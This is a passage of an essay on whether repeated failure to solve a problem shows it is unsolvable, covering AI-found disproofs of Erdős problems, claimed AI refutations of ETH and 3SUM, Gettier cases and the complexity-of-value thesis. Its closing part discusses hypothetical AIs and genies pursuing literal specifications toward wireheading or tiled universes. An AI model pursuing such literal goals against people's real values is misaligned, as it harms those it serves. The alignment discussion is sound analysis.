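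For the harder problems on Bloom's list, it is too early to say. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument for problem 74 elementary, meaning that it needs no advanced theory, though such an argument can still be long. After a superficial look, they think that Astra's six disproofs contain three distinct arguments, so there were probably several ways to settle the question, and people had missed them all. They also warn that experts need time to tell a new idea from a small change to an old method, and that even famously difficult problems may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. This happened with the sensitivity conjecture, whose proof is seven pages long.

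### Ignoring a problem's reputation

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to keep a language model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts the proof or the money runs out. They instruct the model that a problem's difficulty "is irrelevant to your job and must not enter your reasoning". They give the example of George Dantzig, who arrived late to a statistics class, mistook two famous unsolved problems for homework and solved them.

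The system settled 8 of 236 targets its builders had selected as open. In a separate test on six Erdős problems, one attempt with the full instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. But the full instructions also explain the tools, set rules for valid proofs and tell a second model not to endorse giving up, so the test doesn't show how much the advice about difficulty helped.

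The advice is wrong about the evidence, because the next attempt is less likely to solve a problem that has already resisted a lot of effort, but it can still be a good policy. A problem's reputation matters when a researcher is choosing between problems, as in the comparison between one researcher-year and a hundred. Once she has chosen a problem and a budget, worrying about the odds will only tempt her to stop early, which makes her less likely to find a solution if one exists.

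The instructions also call it a fallacy to reason "I cannot prove it, so it must be false", and require a concrete counterexample or a proof of the opposite. This rule is right for a system whose checker accepts only proofs. But failing to prove something can still be slight evidence that it is false, and problem 1, which people had tried to prove since 1931, turned out to be false.

Moalla and colleagues found another reason why some supposedly open problems had short solutions. In several cases, the person who translated a conjecture into Lean had made a mistake, and the system quickly disproved the faulty version. For instance, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture was missing one of its assumptions, so the short disproof was valid for that version but did not apply to the actual conjecture.

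## Computing problems believed hard because no fast algorithm was known

In computer science, a hard problem is one that takes a lot of computing time when the input is long. When researchers can't find a fast algorithm for a problem and can't prove that none exists, they often assume that none exists and work out what would follow. In October 2026 a new algorithm refuted one of the best-known of these assumptions, and two AI companies claimed to have refuted another.

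### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, where n is the input's length. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution within the same kind of limit. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds. Most computer scientists think it doesn't, which they write as P≠NP.

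The central example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule gives up to three options, such as "switch 4 is on, switch 7 is on, or switch 9 is off", and is obeyed if at least one of them is true. Checking one setting of all the switches is quick, but 100 switches have about 10^30 possible settings.

A reduction translates one problem into another, so that a method for the second also solves the first. Suppose you want to colour a map in red, green and blue so that neighbouring countries differ. Each country gets three switches, one per colour. One rule for each country requires at least one of its switches to be on, and three rules for each border prevent the two countries from sharing a colour. A map with 50 countries and 100 borders becomes a 3-SAT problem with 150 switches and 350 rules, and any setting that satisfies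 all the rules gives a valid colouring.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP translates into a satisfiability problem, and Leonid Levin independently found a similar result. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if every problem in NP translates into it. Richard Karp listed 21 NP-complete problems in 1972, including 3-SAT, and researchers have since found thousands. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

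### The case for P≠NP

No one has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem in half a century of work. Reductions make this stronger evidence of hardness than it would be for a single problem, because failure on any one of these problems is evidence about all of them. People who schedule airline crews and people who lay out circuits work on different problems with different methods, but if P equalled NP, either group could have found an algorithm that solved the other's problem too. Suppose that 100 such groups each had a 5% chance of finding a fast algorithm if one existed. If they worked independently, the chance that all of them would miss it is 0.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 170 in favour of P≠NP. If there were also a 20% chance that all the groups would miss it for the same reason, the ratio would fall below 5.

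People have also made fewer attempts to find a fast algorithm than the number of NP-complete problems suggests. Someone who learns that her problem is NP-complete usually stops looking for a fast exact algorithm and instead looks for approximate answers or solves special cases, so many of these problems may have received little serious effort after they were shown to be NP-complete.

Another argument for believing that P≠NP is that P=NP would have astonishing consequences. A practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would let a computer find any reasonably short proof about as easily as it checks one, and break the encryption that protects online payments. But calling these consequences astonishing mostly repeats the belief that they are unlikely. It adds evidence only if people have tested the consequences separately. Codebreakers have done so for encryption, since they have had strong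 reasons to look for a fast way to factorise large numbers, but any who succeeded might have kept it secret.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has made a stronger argument based on near misses. In some 3-SAT problems, every rule mentions exactly three different switches. Only one of the eight settings of those switches breaks the rule, so a random setting obeys seven-eighths of the rules on average, and a fast algorithm can always find a setting that does at least that well. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that P would equal NP if a fast algorithm could guarantee any fixed fraction above seven-eighths, even if the guarantee covered only problems where some setting obeys every rule.

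Other problems have similar boundaries, with a fast algorithm on one side and a proof of NP-completeness immediately on the other. If P equals NP, fast algorithms exist on both sides, and researchers seeking only a slightly better approximation have repeatedly stopped just short of accidentally proving that P equals NP. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone having set out to prove it.

Most researchers in the field believe that P≠NP. In polls by William Gasarch of the University of Maryland, the share of respondents who held this view rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Most of the rise came because fewer people declined to choose. Among those who picked a side, the share was already 87% in 2002, so another 17 years without a fast algorithm hardly changed it.

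### Reasons for doubt

The inference had already failed once, for the much older problem of multiplication. In 1960 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps, as the school method does. Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, later recalled Kolmogorov's reasoning that people had multiplied this way for thousands of years and would have found a faster method if one existed. Karatsuba found a faster method within a week.

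To multiply 47 by 86, the school method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes four multiplications. Karatsuba's method needs three: 4 × 8 = 32, 7 × 6 = 42 and (4 + 7) × (8 + 6) = 154. Subtracting the first two from the third gives 80, the number of tens, so the answer is 3,200 + 800 + 42, or 4,042. Applied repeatedly to halves of long numbers, the method reduces the steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers from n² to about n^1.58. It is simple by almost any standard, but nobody had found it before Karatsuba.

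The definition of P also counts an algorithm that takes n^1,000,000 steps as fast, although nobody could run it and no practical search is likely to have found it. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of the analysis of algorithms, suspects that P equals NP because there are so many possible algorithms, but that a proof wouldn't give us one we could use. The failed searches are good evidence that no algorithm with a small exponent exists, but very little evidence against the unusable kind that Knuth suspects exists.

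Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, estimated in a 2019 essay that P≠NP has an 80% chance of being true.

Attempts to prove that no fast algorithm exists have failed for just as long. This is roughly what we'd expect even if P≠NP is true, because theorems known as barriers suggest that a proof may be very hard to find. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay considered computers with access to a black box that instantly answers certain questions. They showed that P equals NP with some boxes but not with others, so no argument that works equally well with any box can settle the question. Many standard techniques work with any box. Later barriers rule out other families of proofs, though one of these results assumes that strong encryption exists.

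The 1975 result also shows that no argument that works with every box can prove P=NP. Any attempt at a fast algorithm that treated the rules of a problem as a black box was therefore bound to fail, even if P=NP.

### What ETH and the 3SUM hypothesis rested on

P≠NP says only that 3-SAT has no algorithm bounded by a fixed power of n. It would allow one that takes 2^√n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH:

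there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n switches in 2^(δn) steps

Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Researchers cut this to about 1.62^n in the 1980s, 1.33^n in 1999 and 1.31^n by 2011. As a power of 2, the exponent fell from n to 0.69n, then 0.42n, then 0.39n. Under ETH, the coefficient of n can't get arbitrarily close to zero. The slowing progress fitted ETH, but it could also have happened because everyone was refining the same few methods.

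ETH was useful because reductions carry precise running times from one problem to another. Anthropic has counted more than 800 papers that relied on it, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. In his essay, Williams gave ETH a 70% chance of being true, but only 25% to a still stronger version, SETH, which says that as the rules get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying every setting.

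The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Computers already solve it fairly quickly. The method that students learn sorts the numbers and then, for each one, moves two pointers inward from the ends of the list to look for a pair that cancels it. This takes about n² steps. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, which would rule out even n^1.9999 steps.

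In decades of work on 3SUM, researchers had improved on n² time only by powers of log n. They had also proved that any algorithm that examines the numbers only by testing the sign of a weighted sum of three of them needs on the order of n² tests. Many other problems, especially in geometry, had turned out to be at least as hard as 3SUM, and no one had found faster algorithms for those either. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and others still called n² a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

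### A faster algorithm for 3SUM

Eight months later she helped present an algorithm that broke the barrier. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows how to solve 3SUM for whole numbers using on the order of n^1.9992 steps. The same idea beats the n³ barrier for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, a problem that had its own hardness hypothesis. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. The two researchers then simplified and extended it, and take responsibility for the paper. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

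Known reductions turn 3SUM into a problem about multiplying two tables of numbers, one tall and thin, the other short and wide. The product is a huge square table, but 3SUM needs only some of its entries. Computing those entries one at a time is too slow, and even writing down the whole table takes too long. The new algorithm starts from a fast method for computing the whole table, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and skips every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries. This wouldn't save enough time with most fast methods, but Coppersmith's relies on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage had found a year earlier, and its structure makes a large share of the operations unnecessary.

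Researchers devised most of the reductions in this argument to show that other problems were hard. A reduction from 3SUM to a second problem shows that the second is hard if 3SUM is. It also gives a fast algorithm for 3SUM if the second problem turns out to have one. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used the reductions in this second way.

Specialists had thought they understood why the table problem was hard. Fast multiplication methods seemed useful only for computing every entry, so specialists did not expect these methods to help when only a sparse set of entries was needed. Many regarded the problem as one of the most reliably hard in the area.

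### The claimed algorithms for 3-SAT

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and Anthropic announced another within hours. Both companies dated their proofs to 16 October. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, summarise the claims, each algorithm counts the settings that obey all the rules in

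2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. No fixed δ can survive that, so ETH is false if either proof is right.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods without advanced mathematics. They start by giving each rule a score of 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. They then multiply the scores of all the rules for each setting and add up the products. The total is the number of settings that obey every rule.

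If the switches fell into two groups of 50, with no rule involving both, you could count each group's good settings and multiply the counts. That means trying about 2 × 2^50 settings instead of 2^100. Difficult problems don't split like this, because the rules tie all the switches together. So the algorithm adds an imaginary dial, T, that gradually changes which switches the rules apply to. At T = 0 the rules are the original ones. At certain other positions the problem nearly splits into small groups, and the total takes much less computation to find. The total follows a polynomial curve as T changes, so enough information from those positions determines the whole curve, including its height at T = 0.

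Their example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. The rules share switch 2, so their settings can't be counted separately. If switch 2 in the second rule is replaced by a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into one part with three good settings and another with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so going back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

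In a large problem, some links between teams remain at every dial position. The algorithm handles them by summarizing each team with a few values, such as how many of its switches are on, and trying every combination of those values. It also computes slopes, slopes of slopes and so on, and the amount of computation this takes grows quickly. Much of the proof, which is about sixty pages long, is about keeping the computation for all of this below 2^n steps.

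Whether the claims are right is still officially open. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising a review of them. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three said their involvement was not a certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which the company agreed to publish. On 28 November, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reported that no human had yet confirmed either proof.

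Both companies say that Lean has checked their results. OpenAI's check covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, though Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it is still strong enough to refute ETH. Anthropic's paper, which Novaknown quotes, says that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared it with the printed version. Lean would catch a false step, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and mistranslated conjectures have misled AI systems before. Here the statement is short enough for specialists to inspect. Two different proofs support the same conclusion, and several researchers have already worked through the details to calculate exact constants. The claims are probably right but not yet established.

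### Where the inference failed

The lack of a fast algorithm for 3SUM was misleading evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis, mainly because the many attempts to find one shared a blind spot. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, point out that algorithm designers usually treat matrix multiplication as a black box and had rarely gained anything by changing how it works inside. Alman and Vassilevska Williams were an exception. Before Claude found the algorithm, they had tried without success to skip unneeded operations, using other identities, including a set that is later and more famous than the one that worked. Their approach was right, but to outsiders their failure would have looked like evidence that it was hopeless.

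The theorem about weighted sums of three numbers also made the problem seem harder than it was. It is correct, but it covers only one type of algorithm. There was already reason for caution, because Kane, Lovett and Moran had shown that if the tests may involve six numbers at a time, the number of tests drops from about n² to little more than n. (That didn't give a fast algorithm, because choosing the tests also takes time.) The new algorithm works differently, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

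If the claims hold, the main mistake in ETH was to state a stronger bound than the evidence supported. The evidence was that nobody had pushed the exponent far below 0.39n, but ETH ruled out every exponent that grows even slightly more slowly than n. Even if the hidden constant in the new bound were 1, which is far too generous, the exponent would drop to 0.39n, the level existing algorithms had reached by 2011, only at around 10^78 switches. Someone trying to make 3-SAT solvers faster could not have noticed such an improvement. It could be found only by proving a theorem, so only theorists' failures to find it were evidence that it didn't exist.

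The agreement between the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and known algorithms was weaker evidence for ETH than it seemed. For many problems on planar graphs, for example, the best algorithms take about 2^√n steps, and ETH implied that the exponent couldn't grow more slowly than √n. People reasonably saw this match as a success, though they would have seen the same match if ETH were false by only a logarithmic factor.

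There may also have been too few attempts. The 800 papers that relied on ETH weren't attempts to refute it, and someone who has built a career on an assumption has little reason to spend years attacking it. There is no record of how many people tried. Two companies' models found a refutation on the same day, which suggests that a capable searcher who tried seriously could have found one. But the models drew on much the same literature, and the companies may have made many unsuccessful attempts.

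In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Williams called himself a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis and said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof. Such an explanation would also have helped show whether people had overlooked an available idea or had never come close to it.

### Whether the new algorithms are simple

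A sixty-page proof isn't a simple solution, so if nothing shorter had followed, people who concluded from the long search that 3-SAT had no *simple* subexponential algorithm would have been right, and wrong only to conclude that it had none at all. But on 28 November, a month after the first two refutations, Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. An elementary argument can still be long, so this weakens the conclusion that there was no simple algorithm but doesn't disprove it.

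If ETH is false in the way the companies claim, then in one sense a short algorithm has been available since 1973. Levin's search method, published that year, would find a good setting in subexponential time whenever there is one, because it is never more than a constant factor slower than the best program. Nobody knew it was this fast, because until the 2026 proof nobody had shown that a subexponential program exists.

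Researchers looking for a fast 3SUM algorithm had plainly missed a short one. The original paper took about 18 pages to explain its central routine, and Karingula and Lovett soon cut the explanation to 7. By 17 November, Chan and colleagues had a different algorithm for whole numbers that doesn't use matrix multiplication, and they describe the complete solution in about 5 pages.

They treat a binary number as the set of positions where it has a 1. If two numbers never have a 1 in the same position, adding them involves no carrying, and the set for their sum is the two sets combined. For example, 101 (5) plus 010 (2) is 111 (7), but 101 (5) plus 011 (3) involves carrying and gives 1000 (8). The algorithm repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random, in a way that preserves sums, until any pair it is looking for is very likely to have had no overlap at least once. Finding three matching numbers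 then means finding two sets with no overlap that combine into a third. A standard method for that already existed, and Björklund and colleagues had described in 2010 how to trim it to compute only the answers needed.

So most of the ingredients had been in print for sixteen years. Jesper Nederlof told Chan and colleagues that he had circulated some similar ideas about one step in an unpublished note in 2022. The reduction still needed new technical work, and unlike Karatsuba's trick, a five-page argument for specialists isn't something anyone could have spotted. But specialists can state the answer briefly, and decades of failure to find it had persuaded many of them that no fast algorithm of any length existed.

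### What this means for hardness in practice

None of these results makes computers noticeably faster. For a million numbers, reducing n² to n^1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting the new algorithm's overheads. Halving the steps would require about 2^1250 numbers.

The 3-SAT algorithms are even further from use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem has to be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. With several improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^(8.6 billion) switches. Majdoddin also argues that better engineering can't close the gap. The algorithm belongs to a family that repeatedly rewrites a network of tables as a sum of simpler networks and merges groups of tables. No algorithm of this family that arranges the tables in grids can gain anything below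 about 2^6000 switches, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

The 2^6000 figure comes from a paper that Majdoddin wrote with extensive help from Claude. It is based on a simplified model that keeps only the main term of the running time, and it doesn't apply to OpenAI's algorithm. Dias and Lima traced the constants through one of the proofs for OpenAI's algorithm. They found that, for problems with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees no improvement over trying every setting until the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

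If the claims hold, 3-SAT is no longer hard by the definition that requires computing time to grow exponentially without limit. They don't affect whether it is hard in the practical sense of taking too long at sizes people can write down. ETH was never a reliable guide to practical hardness, because it concerns the worst cases. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with hundreds of thousands of switches, since the ones that arise in checking circuits and software are rarely the worst. Heule and colleagues' 200-terabyte proof about colouring whole numbers came from a program that solves satisfiability problems.

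### What to assume instead

According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues think that most results based on ETH need only a small change. They propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, or SH, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT it amounts to this:

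for every fixed ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n switches in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps

SH rules out an exponent of n^0.99 but allows n divided by a power of log n, so the new algorithms don't contradict it. Where ETH implied that a problem on flat networks needs an exponent that grows like √n, SH still rules out n^0.49. The four assumptions about satisfiability now stand as follows:

| Assumption | What it rules out | Williams's estimate in 2019 | If the October claims hold |
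|---|---|---|---|
| SETH | Doing much better than 2^n when rules are long | 25% | False |
| ETH | Exponents that grow more slowly than n | 70% | False |
| SH | Exponents of n^0.99, or any other fixed power below n | None given | Open |
| P≠NP | Running times bounded by a fixed power of n | 80% | Open |

SH rests on the same failed searches as ETH did, but it is a safer conclusion because it claims less. It also has a little support from a proof by Majdoddin that no algorithm in a restricted group within the rewrite-and-merge family can get the exponent down to n^(1−ε). Brunner and colleagues discuss weaker assumptions to use if SH fails as well.

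The weaker assumption implies less, because SH doesn't distinguish bounds that differ by a logarithmic factor. Suppose there are k groups of k people, and you want to choose one person from each so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better than trying all k^k choices, but SH doesn't imply this. Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming this bound directly. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) instead recovers many of the old results from an established assumption, that finding k people who all know one another in a crowd of n takes time involving larger and larger powers of n as k grows.

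Computational geometers also have to replace the 3SUM hypothesis. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) proposes assuming that no algorithm for finding k evenly spaced numbers in a list is substantially faster than the obvious one when k is at least 4. The only reason it gives is that nobody knows a faster algorithm, which was also true of 3SUM until October. Probably fewer people have looked for a faster algorithm for this problem than for 3SUM. The new assumption is useful for organising research, as the old hypothesis was, but the evidence doesn't justify great confidence that it is true.

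Some researchers want a structural reason before they call a problem hard. Luo and Xu (2026), in *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness*, start from cases where part of a problem provably doesn't determine the answer. For example, in a puzzle with two switches and four rules, the first three rules might eliminate every setting except "both on", while the fourth, which you haven't read, could allow or forbid that setting. You can't work out which from the first three. Luo and Xu suggest that obstructions like this can give a logical foundation for assumptions about hardness.

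But an algorithm can read all four rules. The obstruction comes from missing information and doesn't limit how quickly a computer can work once it has everything. Luo and Xu acknowledge that speed is a further question. Critics have also objected strongly to the wider research programme. *SAT requires exhaustive search* is an earlier paper that Xu co-wrote. Aaronson dismissed it as nonsense, and Williams was among those who asked the journal to retract it.

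It is still sensible to ask for structural reasons to believe a problem is hard, but the 3SUM case shows the need to check which algorithms those reasons cover. The structural theorem about 3SUM covered only one type. Håstad's theorem is more useful because it makes no assumption about how an algorithm works. If any fast algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than seven-eighths of the rules, then P equals NP. The theorem doesn't prove that no such algorithm exists, but it means that researchers who look for better approximations are also testing P≠NP.

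If ETH is false, Williams's estimates imply that the probability of P≠NP falls from 80% to one third. ETH implies P≠NP, so the 80% consisted of 70% for both being true and 10% for P≠NP being true without ETH. Ruling out ETH removes the 70%, leaving 10% for P≠NP and 20% for P=NP.

That is a bigger drop than most of the field would accept, and there are two arguments against it. The first is that the news was more specific than "ETH is false". The claimed algorithms barely improve on exponential time, and far faster ones would exist if P equalled NP. If such a small improvement is four times as likely to turn up first when P≠NP, the probability that P≠NP goes back up to 67%. Four is probably too high, because a fast algorithm of Knuth's kind would be so hard to find that a small improvement would likely come first even if P equalled NP.

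The other is to reject the starting numbers. Someone who gave P≠NP 95% and ETH 70% would still give P≠NP 83% after losing ETH, even without the first argument. How far confidence in P≠NP falls depends on how much probability a person had given to 3-SAT being hard, but slightly less hard than ETH says. The near misses in approximation are a good reason to have given that a lot, because they support P≠NP without showing that the exponent must grow in proportion to n. An algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99 would be a more serious warning, since it would also refute SH.

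## Whether failed attempts show that human values have no simple statement

An algorithm that other people could check refuted the 3SUM hypothesis. A philosopher who proposes a short statement of what people value can't offer anything that can be checked in the same way. She can compare the statement with people's judgements about particular cases, but when the two disagree, either could be wrong. Philosophers trying to define knowledge have had the same problem for more than sixty years.

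### The definition of knowledge

Before 1963, the accepted theory was that knowledge is justified true belief. A false belief isn't knowledge, even if it feels like it, and a true belief without good support "may as well be a lucky guess", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* puts it.

That year Edmund Gettier described cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. In a well-known later example, you see a dog in a field and take it for a sheep, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind it. Your belief that there is a sheep in the field is true, and you have good reason to hold it, but you are right only by luck.

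Philosophers tried short repairs to the definition of knowledge. One added that the belief must not rest on anything false, which excludes the sheep case because you mistook a dog for a sheep. In a later case, Henry drives through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. His belief that he sees a barn rests on nothing false, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) report in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that every new definition has met new counterexamples.

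In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson treated the repeated failure to analyse knowledge into simpler parts as evidence that nobody can do it. He had other reasons too. Everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what to add to "coloured" to get "red" without mentioning red, and he thought knowledge might be related to true belief in the same way.

He concludes that knowledge is basic, and that definitions of it fail because it isn't built out of anything simpler. Short definitions would also fail if the correct one were very long, so the failures alone can't show whether knowledge is basic or complicated.

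In *What good are counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) questioned whether the definitions had failed at all. Intuitions are often unreliable, and he argued that respecting the faulty ones would mean giving up a simple, systematic and largely successful theory for a complicated and idiosyncratic one. For instance, biologists who insisted on calling whales fish because they look like fish would have to complicate their other claims about fish. The intuition that you don't know about the sheep might be a mistake of the same kind. He thought it possible, though perhaps not likely, that we should keep the old definition.

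Other philosophers have argued both for and against defining knowledge as justified true belief. In *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, McGinn answers "Yes, despite the counterexamples." *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines Weatherson's defence of the definition and offers a new defence, but still concludes that the definition is wrong. It also notes that people's intuitions about Henry are divided.

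Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, connects the dispute with overfitting, the statistical problem that a curve passing through every measurement usually follows the errors as well as the pattern. Suppose that philosophers judge 100 cases and that each judgement has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The true theory then has only about a 0.6% chance of agreeing with all 100 judgements. The lack of a simple theory that fits every case is therefore almost no evidence against simple theories, since it would very probably happen even if one of them were true.

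The number of conflicts is better evidence. With the same error rate, the true theory would conflict with about five judgements, and the chance of it conflicting with 20 or more is only about one in ten million. But this assumes that the errors are independent. If there is a 10% chance that a common bias would produce that many conflicts by itself, 20 conflicts can give a likelihood ratio of at most 10 against the theory.

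Philosophers publish the cases that cause trouble for a definition, so we can't tell from a long list of counterexamples how often the definition gets ordinary cases right. But some counterexamples come with an explanation of what the definition leaves out. Suppose you mistake a dog for a sheep and conclude that there is a sheep in the field, and there happens to be one out of sight behind a hill. Your belief is justified and true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge, because your reasons for it have nothing to do with why it is true. An intuition is harder to dismiss as noise when we can give a reason for it.

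### The complexity-of-value thesis

*Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a standard formulation of the claim that human values have no simple statement. It concerns an AI that would do the right things without ever looking at humans again once it was finished. According to the thesis, this AI's preferences would have a long description length because they would have to contain a large amount of data, and an AI with a short list of simple goals would not do acceptably well.

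The thesis excludes what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, such as an instruction to study people and work out what they want. That instruction is short, but all the detail about what people want still has to come from studying them. The thesis also excludes a short program that could identify human values only by using an unrealistic amount of computing power or by creating and discarding civilisations.

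Three further claims would together imply the thesis:

1. **Intrinsic complexity:** what we value comprises many independent facts that no single simple rule generates.
2. **Incompressibility:** attempts to reduce these facts to one elegant principle fail.
3. **Fragility:** if a small part of the specification is missing, most of the value may be lost.

Arbital illustrates intrinsic complexity with an imaginary conversation about worthwhile happiness. An AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When its teacher objects that relationships should be real, the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have derived from the earlier ones.

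The entry contrasts values with the search for truth, which it describes as having a simple core: a preference for hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Humans who evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later understand the motion of the planets. If Arbital is right, there is a short account of how to form accurate beliefs, even though nobody has found a short definition of knowledge that fits every case. Likewise, ethics could have a simple core even if no short definition of "good" matched all our intuitions.

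Philosophers debate an older version of this question, which is whether only one thing is good in itself (value monism) or several things are (value pluralism). In *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, Heathwood (2015) describes three main kinds of monism about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is pleasure, desire theorists say it is getting what you want, and perfectionists say it is developing the traits that are distinctive of us or are excellences in their own right.

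Calling "pleasure or knowledge" a single good doesn't turn a pluralist theory into a monist one. Heathwood's test is to ask what makes each good thing good. A hedonist says coffee and logic proofs are good for the same reason, that they are pleasant. Someone who also values knowledge for its own sake has to give two different reasons.

Monism is different from simplicity, though the two are easy to confuse. A pluralist could list two goods that are easy to define, while a hedonist might need a very long definition of pleasure to distinguish it from a number in a computer's memory. Desire theories can be stated in one line, but applying them requires finding out what people desire. In Arbital's terms, they are meta solutions, so a desire theorist can be a monist and fully accept the complexity thesis.

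### Single principles and their counterexamples

One argument for the thesis is that every proposed principle gives the wrong answer in some case. It runs:

1. If a principle correctly states what is valuable, it agrees with our reliable judgements.
2. Every simple principle that anyone has proposed conflicts with some reliable judgement.
3. So none of the proposed principles is correct.
4. So probably no simple principle is correct.

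The best-known counterexample to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give you convincing, pleasurable illusions for the rest of your life. Many people think this life would be more pleasant than a normal one but less good, so pleasure can't be all that matters.

Muehlhauser and Helm extend the method by imagining a genie that enforces any moral theory it is given, literally and throughout the universe. If you ask for as much pleasure as possible, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one delightful moment forever. If you ask for as little suffering as possible, it painlessly kills everyone. If you ask for satisfied desires, it might find it easier to rewire people so that they want only to lie on the ground. Strict rules also have unacceptable results. A strict duty to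 keep promises would require you to walk past a car crash to be on time for a lunch you had promised to attend.

The experience machine counts against hedonism but not against monism in general. As Heathwood points out, a desire theorist, who is also a monist, can say that life on the machine is worse because people there don't get what they want, which includes actually doing things and having real friends. Some philosophers still think pluralists explain such cases better overall.

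Our judgement about the machine may also be biased. Suppose you learned that you had been on it since childhood and could leave for a duller life you knew nothing about. If you would rather stay, your reluctance to plug in probably came partly from not wanting to give up the life you have. Most of the genie's worlds are so unlike anything people have experienced that our judgements about them could easily be less reliable than our judgements about promises and friends.

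Even if all these judgements are right, the inference from "none of the proposals is correct" to "no simple principle is correct" depends on how varied the proposals were. Pleasure, desire and the development of human excellences are different ideas, so their failures are better evidence than the failures of three versions of hedonism would be. But there are far more short principles than philosophers have seriously defended, and several of the genie's worst worlds come from the same assumption, that units of something good can be added up with no limit on repetition. Under a principle that assumes this, the best possible world consists of whichever unit takes the fewest resources to make, copied endlessly. A principle that did not count exact copies would avoid that result, though it might well have other problems.

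In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky complained about people who announce one great principle and then defend everything else they value as a way of serving it. They start from what they already care about and look for a way to justify it by the principle, so a bad principle can look adequate to its inventor. Some failed proposals were therefore hardly attempts to find the right principle, and their number overstates how hard people have searched.

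Muehlhauser and Helm conclude only that people haven't *yet* identified a moral theory that would produce a universe they want if something enforced it everywhere. They recommend theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions. Those theories are short to state, but like other desire theories, they get their content from people.

### Lists of goods

Another argument starts from the many things that people seem to value for their own sake. W. D. Ross, in a book of 1930, listed four goods: virtue, innocent or deserved pleasure, the distribution of pleasure and pain according to virtue and vice, and knowledge. William Frankena's list is much longer, and ranges from life, health and friendship to adventure, self-expression and a good reputation. The argument runs:

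1. People value each of these things for its own sake.
2. Nobody can fully explain the value of each one by the value of the others.
3. So several different things are good in themselves.
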